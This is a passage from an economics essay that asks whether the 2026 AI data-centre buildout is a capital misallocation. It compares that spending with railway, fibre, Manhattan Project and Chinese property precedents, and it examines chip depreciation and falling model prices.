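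The best evidence for their answer is that the three large cloud businesses are all growing quickly. Chittum reports that in the third quarter Azure's revenue rose 48% and Google Cloud's more than doubled, while AWS was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years. They can't all be growing by taking customers from one another. Some of the growth replaces computing on companies' own machines, which Jassy says still account for 85% of the world's spending on information technology. Some also comes from AI labs that are racing each other and may be in a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

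Demand can keep growing only if the final customers get enough out of AI to keep paying for it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar point in July. He wouldn't call the boom a bubble, Stanciuc reports, but said it would end badly unless AI raised GDP.

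## The case that investors may lose while society gains

Some defenders of the AI boom, unlike Nadella, call it a bubble. They accept that many investors may lose their money but argue that society will still gain overall. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, took this position at a technology conference in Turin in October 2025. Paoli (2025), in *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, quotes him describing AI as "a kind of industrial bubble, as opposed to financial bubbles".

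Bezos judges bubbles by what they leave behind after the crash. A banking bubble like that of 2008 is "just bad", according to Female Invest's *Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as ‘good’ kind of bubble*. But the industrial bubbles of the 1990s left fibre-optic cable that outlasted many of the companies that laid it, and life-saving drugs from biotechnology firms. Biotech investors lost heavily, and Paoli cites a 2004 Wall Street Journal report that public biotech companies had run up more than $40 billion in net losses. Bezos also conceded that investors struggle to tell good ideas from bad ones during such bubbles, so they fund both.

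Society could gain in two ways. Customers may get more out of AI than they pay for it, depending on how the value of a new technology is split between its builders and their customers. After a crash, new owners may also buy the data centres cheaply and put them to better use, depending on how long the equipment lasts.

### How little innovators keep

The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new ideas goes to the companies that develop them. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, its rivals copy the method, the price falls and customers get most of the saving. Investors who overlook this commit what Nordhaus calls the alchemist fallacy. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, explains the name: if someone worked out how to turn lead into gold, everyone would soon know how, and gold would no longer be worth much. Nordhaus (2005),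 in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blamed this mistake for the 1990s bubble in technology shares.

According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation in American business outside farming since the Second World War. They capture about 7% at first, and that share then shrinks by about 20% a year. If an innovation is worth $100 million a year, its inventor makes $7 million from it in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million in the eleventh. Harford gives 3.7% for 1948–2001, which would still leave everyone else with 26 times as much as the innovators.

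Harford infers that AI could be very good for society and catastrophic for investors. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from Nordhaus's estimate, which counts only profits above the normal return on an investment. A company that keeps 2% of the gain has therefore already covered its cost of capital. Nordhaus's work shows that customers can benefit enormously without making investors rich, but not that investors lose money. His estimate is also an average over half a century, so it can't establish that this $700 billion will produce any gain to share.

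### Perez on speculation

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the Venezuelan economist Carlota Perez gives speculators a useful role in technological revolutions, which she divides into two periods. During the installation period, a new technology's early successes attract speculators, who pay for far more infrastructure than anyone yet needs. Then the bubble bursts. In the deployment period that follows, businesses throughout the economy reorganize around the technology, often using infrastructure whose first owners lost their money. In his Stratechery essay *The Benefits of Bubbles*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson lists the Industrial Revolution, railways, electricity and the car among the revolutions in which Perez found this kind of crash.

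A mania helps break a deadlock among cautious investors. Nobody wants to pay for a network before it has users, or plan a business around one that doesn't exist. Thompson takes a related point from *Boom*, by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, which argues that a bubble coordinates people. In the 1990s, internet providers and search engines made online shops a better investment, and the shops gave people more reason to go online.

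Thompson adds that the rush produced inventions that outlasted it. In 1999, while competing with Netscape, Microsoft enabled its web browser to update part of a page without reloading the whole page. That made it practical to do office work in a browser and eventually weakened Microsoft's own hold on software.

Carlota Perez thinks the present boom fits her pattern. An August 2025 press report listed on her website quotes her as saying that every cycle of innovation has had its crash and that today's "is no different". Thompson called AI a bubble in November 2025 and hoped it would be a useful one, but in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026) he no longer thought it was a bubble.

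Perez built her theory from technologies that did transform the economy, so it can't prove that AI will. The theory also applies only if the infrastructure survives until people are ready to use it. Railways and fibre, her two most-cited precedents, differ a good deal in how well they meet that condition.

### The British railways of the 1840s

Britain's railways grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,600 miles in 1850, and the total invested in them rose from £67.5 million to £246 million. The figures are from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a history of the boom by a University of Minnesota mathematician. Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or 7.3% of Britain's GDP, and almost all of it came from private individuals.

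Railway shares fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, calculate that dividends fell from 7.0% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850, and had not come close to the old level by 1870. The novelist Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had been issued at £50 and had reached £120, were down to £20. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that the company's older lines earned 10.1% on shareholders' money in 1850, while the lines it added during the boom lost 0.3%.

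The new railway lines did worse than promised on construction costs, revenue and running costs. According to Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, promoters promised that a mile of track would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year. They expected running costs to take 40% of revenue, which would have left £1,200, a return of 6%. In practice, a mile cost at least £30,000 and brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a year, about half of which went on running costs. At £1,300 of revenue, the profit was £650, a return of about 2%.

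Passengers did much better. Their numbers rose 180% during the expansion while the railways' income from them rose only 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. Campbell and Turner attribute part of this fall to competition. In 1843 two thirds of the sections of line in the network had no alternative route by rail, but by 1850 only 18% of those same sections had none, because rival or duplicate lines had opened. The established companies had good reason to build too, because any route they didn't build might go to a competitor. Campbell and Turner compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, and AI companies may be in the same position.

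The railways carried traffic from the day they opened, but demand took about a decade to catch up with their capacity, and the track was still there to carry the extra traffic when it did. By Odlyzko's figures, revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and didn't pass the 1845 level again until 1856.

Britain's other railway booms turned out differently. Odlyzko told Harford that the boom of the 1830s eventually rewarded investors who held on. The 1860s boom was a disaster for investors, and he thinks it is debatable whether the public gained more than investors lost. So even with the same technology in the same country, investors' losses did not reliably bring a gain for society.

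### The American fibre boom

In the late 1990s American companies raced to lay long-distance fibre-optic cable. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new networks at around $100 billion. NYU Stern gives a narrower figure of about $30 billion for laying 90 million miles of fibre. Much of the industry's money was borrowed, so this industrial bubble was also a financial one. As the crash began, telecom companies of all kinds owed $650 billion, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*.

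The builders misjudged both demand and their own technology. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre grew about fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold. Even if demand had then doubled every year, it would have taken seven years to catch up.

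Prices collapsed. A ten-year contract for a line able to carry nearly 600 conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001, Deseret News reported. Builders such as Global Crossing and 360networks went bankrupt. The best-known estimate of investors' losses, by the analyst Craig Moffett, covers much more than fibre. He found that America's cable, mobile, satellite and other telecom networks destroyed nearly $200 billion of value in 2000–2010, according to Fortune (2011). Over the same decade, the number of homes with fast internet connections rose from 2 million to 74 million, and the country's total telecom bill shrank.

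Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, questions the usual account, which Thompson repeats, that the internet grew up on fibre that was almost free because the companies that laid it had failed. His impression, for which he would like better data, is that carriers never connected much of the fibre laid around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. In at least some cases, they pulled the newer fibre through empty pipes that the builders had also buried.

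Some of the unused fibre was planned. Reports in 2001 put the idle share as high as 95%, but Laser Focus World points out that fibre is a small part of the whole system and that carriers deliberately left room for growth. A company that has paid to dig a trench may sensibly put in more strands than it needs. But if Odlyzko is right, the fibre became obsolete before customers wanted it, and only the trenches and pipes lasted.

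### How long chips and buildings last

Ma reports that Marcus was replying to optimists who cite the railways when he argued that chips lose value as better ones appear. What happened to the fibre supports him, since even glass in the ground lost out to a better product. Thompson, who is much more favourable to the boom, makes the same objection. He wrote that most hyperscalers spread the cost of their chips over five years, that this may be generous, and that old chips don't remain as cheap assets for others to use for years afterwards.

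But the companies are buying data centres as well as chips. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's breakdown of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. About 65% went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years.

If the data-centre part lasts 20 years on average and everything loses value at an even rate, every $100 spent leaves about $62 of value after three years, more than half of it in servers. After six years the servers are worth nothing and $24.50 is left. After ten years, about as long as Britain's railways took to recover their revenue per mile, $17.50 is left. Marcus is therefore right about most of the money, though a substantial part goes into things that could outlast a crash.

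These lives are the companies' own accounting estimates, and they don't show how long customers will pay to use a chip. An owner will keep an old server running as long as the rent covers its running costs. The server in the earlier example rented for $135,000 a year and cost $60,000 a year to run. If a new server does twice as much work for the same rent and running costs, the old one can rent for only $67,500, which still covers its running costs, so its owner keeps it on. If the new one does three times as much, the old one can rent for only $45,000, and its owner switches it off even though it still works.

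Where electricity is scarce, an owner may scrap a server that still covers its costs, because a new one would earn more from the same power connection. But a crash would probably slow the development of new chips, which would keep old ones competitive for longer. The rents that five- and six-year-old chips earn are better evidence than the accounts, but they are less reliable while the shortage lasts, because customers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones they would otherwise refuse.

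The buildings and power connections are more comparable than the chips to the track or buried pipe left by earlier booms. Thompson quotes Microsoft's Amy Hood as saying in late 2025 that the company had been short of space and power, not chips. She expected these assets to last 15 to 20 years and was very confident that Microsoft would need them all. Thompson also hopes that demand from AI will get America building power stations again after two decades in which its electricity generation hardly grew, since cheap power would be useful whatever happened to AI.

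A data centre would leave its next owner with more to replace than a railway, though. Whoever bought an empty one after a crash would have to fill it with new servers. If costs were split as they are at Alphabet, the buyer would spend $65 on equipment for every $35 of building, and so would save only about a third of the cost of starting again. The building may also need new cooling and wiring for later chips, and a power connection in a remote place is of little use to anyone who doesn't want to run a data centre there.

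Marcus's objection matters most for capacity that nobody uses at first. A chip that is busy from its first day can produce more value than it cost within six years, so it doesn't need to last longer. Jassy says AWS's new capacity goes straight into use, unlike fibre that sat unused for years. If he is right, most of the public's gain from these servers will come while they are new and will depend on what customers do with them.

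The knowledge gained in the boom would also outlast the chips. If every AI company failed, engineers would still know how to train the models, and anyone could still run the open-weight ones. Thompson counts this among the boom's likely benefits, along with new designs for chips and chipmaking machines, which he thinks would struggle to find funding in calmer times.

### What else the money could have done

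The companies could have misallocated the money even if society gained a lot from it, because another use might have produced more. Suppose investors put in $100 billion and get back $60 billion in today's money, while customers gain $70 billion more than they pay. Society receives $130 billion of value for $100 billion. If another project would have repaid the investors in full and given customers $50 billion of value beyond what they paid, society would have received $150 billion. The first project was better than doing nothing, but it produced $20 billion less than the second would have.

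Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only a few per cent of the gain from a new idea applies to innovation in general, including better batteries and new vaccines, so it doesn't show that AI is a better use of the money. Defenders of the boom would have to show that AI spending brings the public unusually large benefits for each dollar.

Historians have made this kind of comparison for the railways. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that funding them through a bubble left Britain with a very inefficient network that still causes problems. Mark Casson tried to measure the waste by designing an alternative to the network of 1914. It needed 13,000 miles of track instead of 20,000 to provide an equivalent service, and would have cost about 25% less to build. Odlyzko (2016) calculates in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* that the saving would have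 been around 15% of a year's GDP.

Odlyzko accepts Casson's design but doubts that anyone would have built it. Casson believed a stronger government planning office in the 1840s could have avoided most of the waste. But politicians and engineers of the time, including the prime minister, Robert Peel, wanted straight lines between the big cities, and a planning office might well have built more of them. Experts soon considered these lines expensive mistakes. Casson designed his network with 150 years of hindsight, so it was not an available use of the money in 1845.

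The same test applies to the AI companies. If Marcus names a better use for $700 billion, such as power stations without the chips, he has to show that someone would have bought it. Thompson argues that the boom supplies an incentive to build power that had been missing for 20 years. But the companies could also have built more slowly, or returned cash to shareholders who would have invested it elsewhere. To show that the spending is good for society, its defenders need evidence that customers' gains, plus whatever the investors recover, will exceed what those alternatives would have produced.

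## How the spending compares with past projects and past waste

People sometimes credit Marcus with saying that the companies spend the equivalent of more than twelve Manhattan Projects (the American programme that built the first atomic bombs) a year. The figure isn't in Marcus's newsletter post about misallocation or in the phrases that Moneywise quotes from his post on X. Neither his exact wording nor a calculation behind the figure has been found. Moneywise makes its own comparison with the Manhattan Project, but it covers only one quarter of a year.

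The figure of twelve Manhattan Projects may come from a newspaper report. *AI spending is out of control* (New Savanna, 2026) quotes the New York Times reporter Karen Weise, who wrote on 29 April that the four companies' first-quarter capital spending of $130.65 billion was more than three times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Four quarters at that rate would equal more than twelve projects. *Big tech's AI spending problem is getting bigger* (Tech Brew, 2026) says the Times adjusted the project's cost for inflation, so the Times must have used a figure below $44 billion. But four such quarters total only $523 billion. For $700 billion to equal twelve projects, each would have to cost about $58 billion.

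### Redoing the Manhattan Project sum

President Truman put the Manhattan Project's cost at $2 billion when he announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Its cost in today's money depends on the price index. Trend Reader (2026) gives roughly $30 billion, while TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) gives about $36 billion. $700 billion would pay for 23 whole projects at $30 billion each, or 17 at a rounded $40 billion, so the figure of twelve is too low.

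That comparison is between one year of AI spending and the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, which took about four years. The project cost an average of $10 billion a year in today's prices, so the AI companies plan to spend 70 times as much per year.

Both multiples are smaller when spending is measured as a share of GDP. America's GDP was about $228 billion in 1945 and is about $32 trillion in 2026. The $700 billion is 2.2% of 2026 GDP, and the Manhattan Project's entire cost was 0.9% of 1945 GDP, so the $700 billion equals two and a half Manhattan Projects instead of 17. The project took an average of about 0.24% of GDP a year over 1942–45, so the yearly multiple falls from 70 to nine.

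The price-adjusted figures show how much the money would buy. The shares of GDP, which show how much of a country's output goes into a project, are the better guide to what the country gives up. The share for AI spending is slightly overstated, because some of the companies' data centres are abroad.

### Apollo, the interstates and the railways

The Apollo figures in the table come from the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, as reported in Lightsource's *Berkeley Agentic AI Summit 2026 takeaways* (2026). The original cost of the interstate highways is the Federal Highway Administration's final estimate, from 1991, and the modern equivalent is from Trend Reader. The railway figures are from Tunguz. The last row is a projection from Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution that covers all AI data centres in the United States and their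 power supply.

| Project | Years | Cost at the time | Cost in recent prices | Yearly cost in recent prices | Yearly share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–45 | $2 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| Apollo programme | 1961–73 | $25.8 billion | $309 billion | $24 billion | 0.2% |
| Interstate highways | 1957–91 | $129 billion | $500 billion | $14 billion | 0.2% |
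| US railways, peak year only | 1870 | – | $18 billion | $18 billion | 6.0% |
| Four hyperscalers, planned | 2026 | $700 billion | $700 billion | $700 billion | 2.2% |
| All US AI building, projected | 2025–32 | $10.3 trillion | Not adjusted | $1.3 trillion | 3.6% |

Recent prices are roughly those of 2025 or 2026. For the three government projects, the last column divides the original cost by America's total GDP over the same years. This average hides the peaks in spending. The Congressional Research Service puts the peak for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at about 0.4% of GDP. Tunguz gives higher peaks, 0.7% for Apollo and 2.0% for the interstates, but he probably counts NASA's whole budget and other roads. If his $142 billion for 1964 covered only the interstates, that year would account for more than a quarter of the system's entire cost.

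Adjusting for inflation helps little when comparing spending over a long period, as the railway row shows. In today's money, the peak year of American railway building cost $18 billion, less than Meta's capex in the first quarter of 2026. But the American economy was so small in 1870 that this was 6% of GDP, nearly three times the hyperscalers' share in 2026. Britain spent an even larger share of its GDP on railways in 1847.

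Van Nieuwerburgh nevertheless finds that the AI programme would be larger relative to the economy than America's canal, railway, electricity, highway and telecom booms. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tunguz's figure, because Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6% is an average over eight years and Tunguz's 6% is a single peak. The 3.6% is also a projection, which assumes that companies complete 183 gigawatts of AI campuses by 2032 at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Those campuses would cost about $7.5 trillion, and another $2.8 trillion or so would go into projects that open later. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that 183 gigawatts running continuously would use as much electricity as 156 million average American households, more than the country has. If the companies can't get that much power, they will spend less, and less money will be at risk.

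### Why size doesn't show waste

The most expensive item in Tunguz's longer list is the Second World War, which took 37.8% of America's GDP in 1944. Few people would call that a misallocation, although most of the equipment was useless a few years later. Railways are a more mixed case, because trains kept using the tracks after the American boom ended in a crash. The crash bankrupted more than 100 railway companies and began a five-year depression, as Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*.

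The Manhattan Project is also an odd comparison for a commercial investment, because it had no customers and nobody expected it to make a profit. In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), the historian Adam Tooze raises a different objection, arguing that the AI race, unlike the Manhattan Project, is driven by private greed and risky borrowing. He repeats a colleague's point that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. The risk of a crash is a reason to worry about the AI boom ending, but it doesn't show that the data centres are a poor use of money.

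The value that a misallocation destroyed is much harder to estimate than its cost, and a fall in prices is a poor measure of the loss. If a plot of land sells for $1 million and its price then falls to $400,000, the buyer has lost $600,000, but the seller still has the $1 million and the land is as useful as before. If a developer spends $1 million on labour and materials to build an office block worth $400,000, society has lost $600,000 of real resources. Estimates of losses from the great property busts often combine the two kinds.

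### Chinese property and infrastructure

Chinese investment is probably the strongest other candidate for the greatest capital misallocation in history. In November 2014 the Financial Times reported an estimate by Xu Ce and Wang Yuan, two researchers at Chinese state bodies, that 41.8 trillion yuan of investment between 2009 and 2013 had been "ineffective". That was about $6.8 trillion at the time, or about $10 trillion in today's money.

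Broadly, their method compared how much China invested with how much its output grew. If a country once needed 3 yuan of investment for each extra yuan of yearly output and now needs 5, the method counts the additional 2 yuan as wasted. The estimate covers the whole economy, including factories, housing and local-government projects. The method also counts any slowdown as a failure of investment, even though these years followed a worldwide financial crisis that hurt China's exports. A railway that will carry passengers for 50 years looks wasteful by this method if output hasn't risen within five. The true figure could easily be half as large, though the estimate also leaves out some of the heaviest building, which came later.

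A study of individual projects supports the view that waste was common. In *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016), Atif Ansar and colleagues at Oxford compared the costs and traffic of 95 Chinese road and rail projects with the forecasts. They judged that 55% would bring benefits worth less than their cost. But 95 projects are a tiny sample of what China built, and the 55% figure doesn't show how much value those projects lose.

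Chinese local governments borrowed much of the money for roads, business parks and new districts through companies they own. The International Monetary Fund has put these companies' debts at around half of China's GDP, or more than $8 trillion. If a quarter of that paid for things of no value, the waste would be about $2 trillion, but nobody knows the actual fraction.

A larger and more widely quoted figure comes from Barclays, which estimated in 2024 that falling property prices had cost Chinese households about $18 trillion since 2021. Estimates of this kind multiply the fall in prices by the value of all the homes in the country, but most of those homes are still lived in and just as useful as before. The waste is in unfinished towers and towers nobody wants to live in, which Barclays' figure doesn't separate out.

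### Japan and the United States

Japan's 1980s boom was mostly in land prices. The economist Richard Koo, in *The Holy Grail of Macroeconomics* (2008), calculated that Japan lost 1,500 trillion yen of wealth in land and shares after 1990, about three years of GDP. Relative to the economy, that is a much larger fall than China's. But the figure measures a fall in prices from an extraordinary peak, and the land itself still existed after the crash.

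Bank losses are a better guide to the waste, since banks had lent against the land to finance offices, resorts and golf courses. Japanese banks wrote off close to 100 trillion yen of bad loans from 1992 to the mid-2000s, about a fifth of a year's GDP, or roughly $1.7 trillion in today's money. This is still a rough measure, because some of the loans only paid for land, so the sellers gained what the banks lost, and the total leaves out developers' own money. A long recession also ruined some borrowers whose projects had made sense.

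The Federal Reserve told Congress in January 2012 that falling house prices had wiped out about $7 trillion of American homeowners' wealth. This too is mainly a loss on paper. Americans spent about $3.1 trillion on building and improving homes from 2003 to 2006. At the long-run average of about 4.7% of GDP, they would have spent $2.4 trillion. The extra spending was therefore only roughly $0.7 trillion, or about $1.2 trillion in today's money. Even that is probably more than was wasted, since people eventually moved into most of the houses.

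The damage looks far greater if it includes the financial crisis. In *How Bad Was It?* (2013), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the lost output at $6 trillion to $14 trillion by comparing the economy's actual path with its earlier trend. The estimate depends heavily on whether that trend could have continued. It also covers the period after banks failed and credit dried up, so a similar figure for AI would have to include the effects of a crash that hasn't happened.

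If falling prices count as misallocation in China and Japan, they should count for AI too. Servaas Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, notes that Nvidia's market value rose from $0.4 trillion in 2022 to $5 trillion in October 2025. A crash in AI shares could therefore erase many trillions of dollars. But Marcus was talking about money spent on data centres, and share prices can halve even if none of that money was wasted.

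Some of history's worst misallocations can't be usefully measured in dollars. The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, did far more harm than any plausible loss on data centres would. China's government took millions of peasants away from farming, many of them to make steel in backyard furnaces. Much of the steel was useless, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people.

### How much of the AI money would have to be lost

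Even if the companies never recovered any of the $700 billion for 2026, the loss would be 7% of the $10 trillion estimate for China. Adding their spending in 2024 and 2025 brings the total to about $1.3 trillion, according to Evans's figures. The companies would have to keep building for years before AI could become the greatest capital misallocation in history.

The table shows how much of the AI spending would have to be wasted. The third column is based on the assumption that the companies spend $700 billion every year and lose it all. The fourth uses Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion for 2025–2032. The comparison leaves out falls in the price of land, homes and shares.

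| Past loss | Today's prices | Years of $700 billion, all lost | Share of $10.3 trillion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, ineffective investment, 2009–13 | $10 trillion | 14 | 97% |
| Japan, banks' bad loans | $1.7 trillion | 2.4 | 17% |
| United States, extra home building, 2003–06 | $1.2 trillion | 1.7 | 12% |

Losses on AI could plausibly exceed the Japanese and American losses. To exceed China's, almost all of the $10.3 trillion in AI spending would have to be lost, and even that might not be enough, because the figure appears to include future inflation. If the true waste in China was only half the estimate, the share of AI spending that would have to be lost falls to 49%. Storm cites a JPMorgan forecast of $5–7 trillion in data-centre spending for 2026–2030, and even a total loss of that amount would be less than the $10 trillion estimated for China.

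A price war alone would not cause losses on that scale. The $300,000 server in the earlier example still clears $55,000 a year after a price war, so its owner recovers $275,000 over five years and loses about 8%. To lose 97%, the owner would have to clear less than $2,000 a year, which would mean that customers hardly valued the machine.

The loss is larger if it includes what the money could have earned elsewhere, as the definition of misallocation requires. With a required return of 10% a year, the server's five payments are worth about $208,000 on the day of purchase, a loss of 31%. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The biggest bet in history*, uses a required return of 15%, which raises the loss to 39%. If the whole $10.3 trillion lost 31% to 39%, investors would lose between $3 trillion and $4 trillion. That would be one of the largest investment losses ever, but well below the Chinese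 estimate. That figure would also overstate the loss to society, since the customers would have gained from the lower rents.

Storm argues that the spending can't pay off, partly because servers and networking equipment last only three to five years. If the server wore out after three years, its owner would recover $165,000 and lose 45%, before counting any required return. A 45% loss on the whole $10.3 trillion would be $4.6 trillion, close to the lower figure for China.

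China's total exceeds the AI spending by even more when each is measured against the size of its economy. The 41.8 trillion yuan was about 70% of China's 2013 GDP. The same share of America's 2026 GDP would be about $22 trillion, more than twice what Van Nieuwerburgh expects the whole AI programme to cost by 2032.

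## Whether AI models are becoming interchangeable

Marcus's argument about price wars depends on commoditization, in which rival products become interchangeable and buyers choose by price. If this is happening to AI models, the best ones should perform about equally well, and customers should switch between them easily. The price of a given level of quality should also fall, and sellers' profit margins should be thin.

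Thin margins are the strongest of these signs, because prices also fall when a product becomes cheaper to make. Computers of a given speed got cheaper every year in the 1990s, yet Intel, which made most of their processors, earned large profits.

### How close the models are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 close behind with 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. By late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

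Marcus told the short seller Jim Chanos on a podcast that no company now keeps a lead for more than two weeks (龙 summarizes the conversation for Chinese readers in *AI空头”思考*). That is only a slight exaggeration. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, and Astra overtook it on Epoch's index within about a month.

Open-weight models take longer to catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model with the same score becoming available. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier, was 177 days behind. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind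 on cyber*.

Raschka's figures don't show the gap steadily closing. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was later 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 71 days behind in 2026. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the time open-weight models take to match the first closed model with a new kind of ability, such as step-by-step reasoning, halves with each generation. Rivals work out what the leading company did and copy it, sometimes by training on its model's answers.

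Both findings can be true, because a breakthrough can stay exclusive for less time even if the leaders keep moving a few months ahead. But the halving is a weak basis for forecasts, because Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of LLMs into three eras, which allows only two comparisons.

Customers are using open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs such models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice what OpenAI handled at the end of March through its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. The Fireworks total doesn't separate Chinese models from American ones. It is also a poor guide to revenue, because open-weight models are cheap and their share of spending is smaller than their share of tokens.

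### Amazon's Ergo against Claude Opus 5.5

Ergo's test results show how much the remaining gap can matter. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on programming tasks from its own businesses and kept those tasks out of Ergo's training data. Ergo passed 65.4% of them, compared with 85.3% for Opus 5.5 and 80.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But it beat the previous generation of closed models, including GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8%).

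Amazon's Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a public coding test, and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. On FrontierSWE v2, Ergo scored only 31.5%, while Opus 5.5 scored 62.3% (Aleinikov, 2026, *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5*). A customer who looked only at DeepSWE would think the two models were interchangeable. Amazon's private tasks are probably the better guide, because companies can tune their models to well-known public tests and Amazon had no reason to choose tasks that made its own model look worse.

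Ergo achieved a 65% pass rate at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The saving depends on the job, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Bien's *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* gives list prices of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, against $4 and $20 for Opus. When Bien had both models turn a podcast transcript into notes, Ergo cost $0.21–0.35 and Opus cost $1.04. Ergo found 20 working links and Opus found 32, and Bien thought Opus's better result was worth the extra money.

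Whether a customer should pay more depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose Opus costs $10 a task, Ergo costs $1, and their pass rates match those in Amazon's test. On 100 tasks, Opus costs $1,000 and fails 15 times, while Ergo costs $100 and fails 35 times. If fixing each failure takes $60 of an employee's time, the total is $1,900 with Opus and $2,200 with Ergo. Ergo is cheaper only if a failure costs less than $45 to fix.

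Where software can detect failures, the customer can use both models. Ergo tries all 100 tasks for $100, and Opus retries the 35 failures for $350. If Opus can do everything Ergo can, the customer gets the same result as with Opus alone and pays $450 instead of $1,000. Anthropic's sales on this work fall by 65% even though its model is still better. A cheap model can therefore take much of a better model's business without being a full substitute for it.

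### How fast prices are falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science with an OpenAI model cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

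Prices fall fastest just after a new level of ability appears, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. One would expect this pattern if companies have short leads and no moat.

On the podcast, Marcus said token prices had fallen 1,000- to 10,000-fold in two or three years. Token prices have fallen far less than that, but his figure is about right over three years for the cost of a given level of quality, as measured by test scores. At 13-fold a year, that cost falls about 170-fold in two years and 2,200-fold in three.

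*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares list prices per token with the abilities of the models on sale from January 2025 to July 2026. Adjusted for quality, prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The average list price rose about 7% a year. The quality-adjusted fall came entirely from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the ones they replaced. The adjusted price didn't fall from January to July 2026.

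The two studies differ largely because they track different buyers. Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves at roughly the rate Roodman and Bye found. Someone who always buys the newest model pays about as much per token as before and gets a better product. Marcus has the first kind of buyer in mind, while the second keeps the leading companies' revenue up. Zhu also found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. However, Zhu had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch's cost data that were the cheapest at some level of ability, too few to test Epoch's result.

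The average price customers actually paid began to fall during 2026. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that a price index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to under $1 in October. A second index, which the spending-management company Ramp calculates from what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, was down 48% from its February peak.

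These figures overstate the price cuts. Customers who switch to a cheaper model lower Silicon Data's average even if no seller changes its prices. Ramp's index leaves out open-weight models, so switching to them can't explain its fall, but the use of agents can. Agents repeatedly send the model the same long instructions and documents, and companies charge much less for text that the model has already processed and stored. If new input costs $4 per million tokens and stored input costs $0.40, the average price for an agent whose input is 80% stored is $1.12.

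Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have also cut prices, Steve Hou of Silicon Data told Phillips. Marcus correctly predicted the cuts, which happened partly because of cheap open-weight models.

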